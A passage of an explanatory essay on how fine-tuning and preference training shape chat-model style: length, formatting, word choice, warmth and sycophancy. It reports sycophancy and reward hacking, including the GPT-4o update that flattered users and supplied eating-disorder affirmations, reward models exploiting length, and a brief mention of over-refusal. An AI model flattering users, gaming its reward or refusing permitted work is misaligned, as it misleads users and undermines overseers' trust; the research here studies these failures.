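| GPT-4 base with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the official version on the first turn for only two of the nine base models, and both had been in the original URIAL tests. URIAL trailed by much more on the second turn. Its three examples contain no follow-up questions. Using two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral 7B's only from 5.55 to 5.68.

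These are failures of prompting, and SFT doesn't fully share them. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same small sets of high-quality examples, SFT and prompting did about equally well on the first turn, but SFT was clearly better on the second. URIAL's collapse in longer conversations is therefore not evidence against SFT.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how tokens were sampled. When the model always chose the most probable token, base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 with no examples, close to URIAL's 7.00. With looser sampling, the base model's answers got much worse. URIAL's answers got much worse only at the loosest setting, and the official chat version's hardly changed. So the base model's most probable answer is often already a decent assistant's answer, but the model still gives considerable probability to other kinds of text. Further training shifts that probability toward assistant-like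 answers, which is one reasonable meaning of "reliably".

The official chat versions don't show which stage of training does this. *LLM Probability Concentration* offers a partial answer from OLMo 2, whose developers published the intermediate models. It measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. When the 7B model wrote stories, SFT cut this number by 42.3% and accounted for most of the total reduction, though the pattern differed between model sizes. Some of the consistency that people credit to preference training may therefore already be there after SFT. However, a model with few plausible next tokens can still have a bad style, and in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, described earlier, DPO did the narrowing.

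### Lambert's objection

Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he objects that people draw the wrong lesson from this about post-training as a whole. The gains show up on tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but don't always extend to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and improve its scores on many reasoning tests. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing only the post-training. Lambert thinks the idea that post-training draws out what is already in the base model will probably prove correct only for lighter recipes.

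Other work supports him on reasoning. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, trained only the last layer of base Llama 2 to match the chat version. This layer converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token, so training it can change which words the model chooses but not the earlier processing. On average, the modified models recovered 58% of the chat version's gain on school mathematics and 78% of its gain on a test of truthfulness. In one example, the modified model sets out a bakery bill in the same orderly steps as the chat version, but adds $204, $160 and $330 and gets $894 instead of $694. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of alignment is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

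A sceptic can accept all of this, because the argument here is about style, and the tests that Lambert says a few examples can improve are the ones on which style counts most. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers to mathematics questions more often, even though many of them were wrong. This casts doubt on LIMA's human comparisons as a measure of overall quality, but it suggests that a thousand examples can do a lot to improve a model's style.

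Style and ability overlap, though. Writing out a calculation in steps is a matter of style, but it also seems to have made Chen and colleagues' modified models more accurate.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer Lambert and other critics by redefining the hypothesis. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

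C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T, given θ

The program includes any prompt, training examples or added weights it needs, in compressed form. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but a very long one otherwise. The true minimum length can't be computed, so they looked for the shortest programs they could find.

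Some programs were very short: one of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. The untouched base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Under their definition, the hypothesis is consistent with scores that keep improving with more data, because a higher target may need a longer program. But the definition also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since they set no threshold for a short program or a high score.

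They also found that post-training had a large effect. The base Olmo 3 7B needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on following checkable instructions. After post-training, program size made little difference beyond about 1 kilobyte. Some of this effect may come from the post-training data, which included examples for that task. These tests support the general idea behind LIMA, but they didn't measure tone, so they don't show how many examples a model needs to learn a warm or concise manner.

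### The price of good examples

Program length also leaves out how much training it takes to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, and a few kilobytes of added weights may come from training on a much larger dataset. Their results therefore can't settle the claim about how much training is needed, which is the hardest of the three for sceptics to answer.

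The 200 answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote for LIMA come to about 67,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The researchers call the writing laborious and say the approach is difficult to scale up. The job is arguably still small beside the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. Forums supplied most of the other examples for free, but forum users reward the style that suits the forum. On Reddit, the most popular answers were often jokes, so the researchers had to pick suitable ones by hand.

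Copying a chat model is cheaper, but it limits the developer to styles that some model already has. For a new style, people must either write examples or judge what a model writes, and judging is often easier. LIMA's developers also had to look at its output to find out which examples were missing. In 6 of 10 test conversations, the original model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges, and adding 30 examples largely fixed this.

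## Length, layout and word choice

A program can count words, bullet points and bold headings, so these are the easiest parts of style to study. Lambert shows what preference training can add to them by printing two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" One comes from Tülu 3 70B after SFT alone, and the other from the same model after both SFT and DPO.

The SFT model wrote about 290 words of plain prose in four paragraphs. The DPO model wrote about 530 words, starting with two paragraphs of prose, followed by five numbered points, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Every list item opened with a bold label. The DPO model's answer was nearly twice as long even though the developers had used a length-controlled variant of DPO.

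Lambert finds the information in the two answers similar, but some of the longer answer's extra length adds content. It explains that a system can infer a reward function from comparisons between pairs of outputs, the central idea of RLHF, while the SFT answer only mentions preferences in a list of possible kinds of feedback. This comparison isolates preference training better than most because both versions come from the same base model and the same SFT, but it is a single prompt that Lambert chose as an illustration.

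Researchers' usual explanation for such changes is that judges mildly favour a feature such as length, the reward model comes to rely on it as a shortcut, and training then makes the policy produce much more of it.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced length through this whole chain in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to the same question. In Stack, forum votes ranked technical answers. In RLCD, a model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under instructions that made it worse.

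| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward-model score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length after SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the judges slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model strongly favored them, and the policy's answers more than doubled in length. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues compared SFT and PPO answers of about the same length. On WebGPT, the PPO answers scored hardly any higher, so nearly all the improvement came from writing more. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit after SFT, so PPO had less to gain by making them longer.

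The reward model exaggerates the preference for longer answers because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs during training and found that the reward model kept giving both answers similar scores in most of them. The pairs it ranked correctly by a wide margin were mostly ones in which the longer answer was preferred. When it ranked a pair incorrectly by a wide margin, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

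They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R(y) = 1 − | len(y) / L − 1 |

This reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, with L set somewhat above the SFT model's usual length. An AI judge preferred the resulting models to the SFT models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with ordinary reward models. The ordinary reward models were apparently little better than a reward for length alone, at least for these small models and this judge.

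The judge didn't always choose the longer answer, though. On WebGPT, answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and won less often.

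Preference training doesn't have to lengthen answers. In another test, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the policy then wrote answers of 148 tokens, well below the SFT model's 203, and the judge preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the preferred answer in only 52.6% of new pairs, hardly better than guessing, and the RLCD reward model's scores still followed length closely. Balancing works if the judgements contain some other pattern that the reward model can learn, and WebGPT's judgements seem to have contained little besides length.

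### Lists and bold text

Layout shows a similar pattern. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed the feature, and had AI judges compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with a list 75.75% and with emojis 86.75%. Human voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, also tended to prefer longer answers, bold text and lists, though usually less strongly. They didn't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links.

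GPT-4o graded the preference data behind the Tülu 3 answers, so the lists in them may reflect an AI judge's taste more than any reader's. Lambert's 2024 essay in Interconnects, *How RLHF works, part 2*, reports that GPT-4 also picked the winning answers in most popular open datasets of the time, and that those answers tended to come from OpenAI's models or resemble them.

Surprisingly few judgements can create this kind of bias. Zhang and colleagues began with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed all examples of bold text and lists. The table shows how often reward models trained on this data, with small additions, preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

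| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs, and the formatted answer won in all of them. Real judges are less consistent, so a natural dataset would probably need more examples to have the same effect. The reward model somewhat preferred bold text even though its preference data contained none after the formatted examples were deleted. After DPO with that reward model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used more bold text and lists than before.

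The last step in the chain depends on where the training answers come from. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to train a Llama 3 8B model that had only been through SFT. In ordinary DPO, the model wrote all its answers before training. In iterative DPO, it wrote new ones in each of three rounds, and in PPO it wrote new ones throughout. Both PPO and iterative DPO increased the formatting more than ordinary DPO. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. This supports the third explanation, that feedback works best on what the model currently writes, although here the feedback taught a bad habit. Formatting is easier to change than quality, so training for higher scores will change the formatting first.

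Calling a feature a "shortcut" implies that people don't really want it, which may be wrong for lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. For each of 100 pairs per feature, three people chose the version they preferred. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

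The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists about as much. The two disagreed on only about 15% of list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vague claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on additional pairs in which the targeted feature appeared only in the losing answer. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training weakened a preference that people shared.

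### Overused words

Chat models also overuse certain words, such as "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether human feedback is the cause. They had the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "underscore" about 4 times per million words and the Instruct model 125 times. For "nuanced", the rates were 0.6 and 51. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

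The Instruct model had been through both SFT and DPO, so these counts don't show which stage was responsible. Juzek and Ward consider DPO the more plausible cause, since nobody has shown that SFT leads to overused words. That is a weak reason, because an SFT model would naturally learn to overuse words that are overused in its examples. Comparing the SFT and DPO versions of a model like Tülu 3 would be a more direct test.

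Juzek and Ward instead tested whether judges prefer text that contains the suspect words. They generated many versions of 30 abstracts and paired a version with many of these words with one of similar length that had few. They left out "delve" and other words already known as signs of AI writing. They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa because AI companies often hire their annotators in the Global South. After excluding people who answered too fast or failed attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more suspect words.

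The paper reports this preference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but the test treats every rating as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis in the paper, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gives an estimate of 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The paper compares that estimate with zero, but the relevant comparison is an even split of 50%, which is only 1.5 standard errors away. The preference could therefore be due to chance.

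If this preference is real, it could matter a good deal, because a small β amplifies even a narrow majority, as in the example of terse and warm answers. At β = 0.01, the odds of the version with more of the words would rise about 15,000-fold. The model could overuse the words even if no judge noticed them.

The cause of such a preference is also unclear. Juzek and Ward suggest that it might reflect the annotators' age or dialect, or that people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Readers may then come to dislike a word as it becomes familiar. In pairs where the version with more of the words contained "nuanced", 46.6% of ratings favoured that version, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this difference only afterwards and hadn't set out to test it.

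The evidence on sentence patterns is thinner. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studies denying one thing to assert another, as in "Not X but Y". It names RLHF as the most likely main cause but presents this as an inference. Its measurements compare human writing with that of trained assistants and include no base models. Advertising copy and motivational posts, which are common in pretraining data, also use the pattern.

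### Correcting evaluations for length and style

If judges favour long or heavily formatted answers, evaluations that rely on judges will too. AlpacaEval reports how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model, and developers found that they could raise this win rate by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, in simplified form

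log-odds of preferring the model = a(model) + b(instruction) + c · tanh(Δ / s)

where Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point more length makes little difference. The corrected win rate is the average preference that the regression predicts when Δ is zero.

Suppose c is 1 and a model's answers are no better than the baseline's but one standard deviation longer. The model would win about 68% of comparisons, and the correction would bring that down to 50%. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena didn't yet correct its own rankings for length, so AlpacaEval's AI judge must have favored longer answers even more than Arena's voters did.

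The corrected version became AlpacaEval 2, which researchers such as Geng and colleagues were still using in 2025. Some developers now give such scores less weight. Lambert notes that the Olmo 3 team released a version of their model that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions that did best on AI-judged chat tests.

Arena has corrected for layout as well as length since August 2024. Its rankings come from a Bradley-Terry model, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the organisation behind the site added terms for style:

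P(A beats B) = σ( strength(A) − strength(B) + Σₖ γₖ zₖ )

Each zₖ is a normalised version of (fₖ(A) − fₖ(B)) / (fₖ(A) + fₖ(B)), where fₖ counts the tokens, headings, bold passages or lists in an answer. Dividing by the sum gives a 20-token difference more weight between short answers than between long ones. The regression estimates the γ values and the models' strengths together, so wins that the length or layout of a model's answers can account for do not raise its estimated strength.

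Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong rival would win 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so voters' apparent preference for lists may largely be a preference for longer answers.

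Layout has less influence in real use, where answers also differ in content, than it did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. People in that study chose the list version of an answer almost every time, but both versions had the same content, so even a faint preference could decide the choice.

The correction still moved some models a long way. These are their overall ranks in August 2024.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Layout only | Both |
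|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini's high rank surprised many people because it was a small, cheap model. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, Lambert read through its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed that GPT-4o-mini used lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A correction based on token and heading counts can't account for refusals.

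LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. Good answers to hard questions are often long because they include their reasoning, and the regression can attribute some of that quality to length. The corrected ranking may therefore place models too low when their extra words are useful.

Arena, as the site is now called, later added emoji counts and emotional tone to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site used the same technique to adjust for two biases unrelated to style. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. It measures behaviour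 such as whether users download the resulting files or have to try again. Padding should help a model less on measures like these than in a vote.

### Useful structure or decoration?

Lambert thinks people are wrong to treat style as superficial. He considers it closely tied to the information it conveys, and notes that retelling known material well can produce a bestseller such as *Sapiens*. His best example is Llama 3 Instruct, which did extremely well on Arena. The accepted explanation is that people enjoyed its personality, and its answers were more succinct than those of other models at the time. On this view, a model that is more fun to use is a better product, even without new knowledge.

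Critics argue that hurried judges reward the appearance of quality. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd workers, experts and AI models deliberately flawed answers to compare, and found that judges sometimes preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of AI judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

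Lambert acknowledges that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, and that many research models of 2023 and 2024 were tuned for chat tests and then performed poorly in real use. Alibaba found that DPO improved human ratings of its first Qwen models but lowered their benchmark scores. Lambert's example of a good balance is Starling Beta. Its answers also became longer after PPO, but it climbed ten places on Arena. Arena did not yet correct for length, so the rise can't show that the extra words were useful.

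Structure is more likely to be useful, not just decorative, if people still prefer it when the content is the same and they have to think about their choice. The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had to justify each choice in writing, and they still preferred lists. Haste alone is therefore less likely to explain the preference, although the raters were paid workers reading answers to other people's questions.

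A reward model can judge content about as well without favouring bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with separate scores for quality and format. The two scores together had to predict the judges' choices, while a penalty kept the quality score from rising or falling with the amount of bold text and the number of lists. This nearly eliminated the bias. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. On pairs that didn't differ in these formats, the model's accuracy fell by about one point on ordinary chat, barely changed on safety, and rose on difficult chat and reasoning. Deleting every pair that contained formatting instead removed 57% of the data and made accuracy worse in all four areas.

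Neither experiment measured whether formatting helps the reader, which is the point in dispute. Researchers could test this by giving people the same information as prose or as a list and measuring how quickly they find a fact, how well they follow the instructions, and whether they notice a planted error. Useful structure should help with some tasks more than others. For example, numbered steps probably help someone installing software but do little for someone following an argument. Purely decorative formatting would raise the ratings without improving any of these results, and it might make the planted error harder to spot.

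## Warmth, engagement and agreement with the user

Nobody has written a rule that reliably separates a warm reply from a cold one, but most people can immediately tell which of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation is kinder. Lambert explains that RLHF emerged to solve problems like this, where people can't fully express what they want. In his account, SFT gets a model to answer questions dependably, and RLHF makes those answers "reliable, warm, and engaging", as users now expect.

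*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. Its markers of warmth are expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal wording and validating language, though a reply can have all four and still sound insincere. Its automatic measure compares the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, gives a text after phrases such as "My friend said" with the probability it gives the same text after phrases such as "The stranger said".

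A trait that is hard to specify can still be easy to demonstrate. A developer can now ask a chat model to rewrite thousands of replies in a warmer tone and run SFT on the results. People are better at judging comforting replies than at writing them, but that matters less when a model does the writing. The remaining argument for preference feedback is that it might produce a better or more consistent kind of warmth. Its risk is that the reply judges find kinder may be the one that tells the user he is right.

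### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after four days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

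OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within about a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. After SFT, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

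The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the thumbs ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

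A calculation with invented numbers shows how a change of weights could have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the honest one. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 60% and 40%, it trails by 0.2. If both replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives the honest reply 98% of the time with the first weights and 12% with the second.

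OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

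The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that day it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to:

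- treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try new versions before general release
- weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction

This is good evidence that reward signals can change an assistant's manner quickly and against its developer's wishes. The evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback caused the change is weaker, since OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training the model without that feedback. OpenAI also says another reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, so reinforcement learning on scores can make a model either more or less sycophantic.

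### How strongly judges favour agreement

Researchers have suspected that human judgements encourage models to agree with users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks with free-form answers. The assistants admitted to mistakes they hadn't made, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. In Anthropic's published preference data, human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

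Sharma and colleagues also tested selecting answers by their scores from the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2. The more heavily they selected for high scores, the more biased feedback and repeated errors they got. Selecting with a version of the model meant to be less sycophantic gave fewer sycophantic answers. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that human judgements are likely part of the cause of sycophancy.

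Later analysis suggests that people do prefer agreement, but only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three sets of human preferences, including Anthropic's data and votes from Chatbot Arena, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

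That makes it hard to argue that training on preference data always teaches a model to flatter. But as the earlier calculation with terse and warm answers showed, a small β can turn a style preferred by a narrow majority into the style of nearly every answer, so we can't tell from a modest average how sycophantic the trained model will be.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when training on a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Consider one prompt in which the user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the model agrees in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Let M₁ be the average over the agreeing answers of e^(r/β), the factor by which the best possible policy reweights each answer, and M₀ its average over the correcting ones. The share of agreeing answers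 becomes

p′ = pM₁ / ( pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀ )

and subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / ( pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀ )

When the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, everything on the right except M₁ − M₀ is positive, so agreement increases if and only if M₁ is greater than M₀. More generally, the paper proves that any measurable trait becomes more common when it has a positive covariance with e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers.

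When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition reduces to comparing average scores. When β is small, a few answers with very high scores can dominate the average of e^(r/β). In an invented example, the model agrees half the time before training. Every correcting answer scores 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is charming and persuasive, scores 2, so the agreeing answers average only 0.2.

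| β | M₁ (agreeing) | M₀ (correcting) | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 48% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6.36 | 2.72 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 49 million | 148 | over 99.99% |

Light training with this reward makes the model slightly less sycophantic, but heavy training with the same reward makes it agree with the user almost always. A developer would not see this problem in the average scores or in tests run early in training.

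Shapira and colleagues add that the effect disappears when the starting model is so confident that it almost never agrees, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This is a safe assumption only when training is light. With the rewards above and β = 0.1, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing more than 99.9% of the time.

The paper then traces the reward back to the judges. Only pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer can teach the reward model to favour either kind. For each such pair, take the log-odds that judges pick the agreeing answer, and call the average over all the pairs B:

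B = average of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judgements correctly, the agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when B is positive. The kind of answer that wins more often can still have the lower average score. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it repeats something absurd. It wins 54% of the time overall, but the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine. B is therefore about −0.09, and the correcting answers get the higher average score.

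Judges might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. It would apply to the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT, since people usually use them to rate replies to their own messages.

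Their experiments tested the condition on rewards. They took factual questions, added a false suggestion or a challenge from the user, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several ordinary answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers increased agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others, as the theory predicts.

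The reward models scored truthful answers higher on most of the prompts. In a single comparison, a PPO-trained model was still more sycophantic than its SFT version. The answers in the first test were also written specifically for that test, and a model might rarely produce such answers unprompted.

The paper also derives a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty of β log(M₁/M₀) from the score of each agreeing answer whenever M₁ exceeds M₀. This returns agreement to its starting level. Of the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF produces. In the example with β = 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.43 points. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when answers were selected by score. The penalty requires a program that can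 detect agreement, and during training the policy may learn to agree in ways the program doesn't detect.

### Warmth taught by imitation

The strongest evidence that developers can't avoid sycophancy by teaching warmth through SFT comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, containing 3,667 replies, and drew equally on creative, technical, factual and advice requests, refusals and other exchanges. They told GPT-4o to make every reply warmer without changing its meaning or facts, then ran SFT on the rewritten replies with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o itself.

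All five models became much warmer within two passes through the data, and then their scores levelled off. Human raters agreed that the new models sounded warmer than the originals. A few thousand SFT examples can therefore give a model a warm manner, at least when the model is already an assistant. This fits the engagement scores Lin and colleagues got from base models with only three example exchanges.

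The researchers then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On unmodified questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points in general knowledge to 8.6 in medicine. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, so this was a large relative increase. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

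The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence or two from the user.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A statement of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The Oxford Internet Institute's page about its researchers' study gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models will confirm that this doesn't work, while a warmer model may call it an interesting response and become vague about whether it works.

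Warm models were less accurate even when the user stated no belief to agree with. Their error rate rose by 11 points when the user stated a false belief and by about 7 points when the user added nothing, so only about 4 points come from agreeing with the user. The rest is a more general loss of accuracy, which "sycophancy" doesn't describe well.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on the cause:

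- **General damage from training.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one of them. They refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but allowing for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- **Fine-tuning in any style.** Three of the models went through SFT on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
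- **Prompting.** Telling an untrained model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less and not as consistently.

The cold models are the most persuasive check because they had the same prompts and rewriter, though the researchers acknowledge that warm and cold replies may still differ in ways other than warmth. The rewriting may also have introduced errors. GPT-4o was supposed to preserve the facts, but the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o softened corrections in some of the others, SFT would have taught the models to do the same.

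The study shows that a model can become more sycophantic when the final stage of training uses no judge or reward. It doesn't rule out a role for preference training, because some of the five models, all of them already chat assistants, had been through it earlier. GPT-4o, which wrote the examples, had also been through RLHF. The effect of prompting suggests that the models already associated warmth with inaccuracy before this SFT began.

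Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two origins for that association. In human writing, kind people often soften unwelcome truths, so a base model could learn the link in pretraining. Or earlier raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Repeating the experiment on base models, with warm replies written by people, would help separate these explanations. The study also didn't use preference training to make any model warmer, so we can't tell from it whether preference training or supervised fine-tuning reduces accuracy more for the same gain in warmth.

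SFT and preference training offer different remedies. With SFT, every example has to be warm and honest, and the researchers suggest modeling them on the replies of skilled therapists. With preference pairs, a developer can compare a warm correction with an equally warm answer that gives in to the user, so that the main difference is honesty. Researchers would still need to test whether such pairs work.

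### Character training

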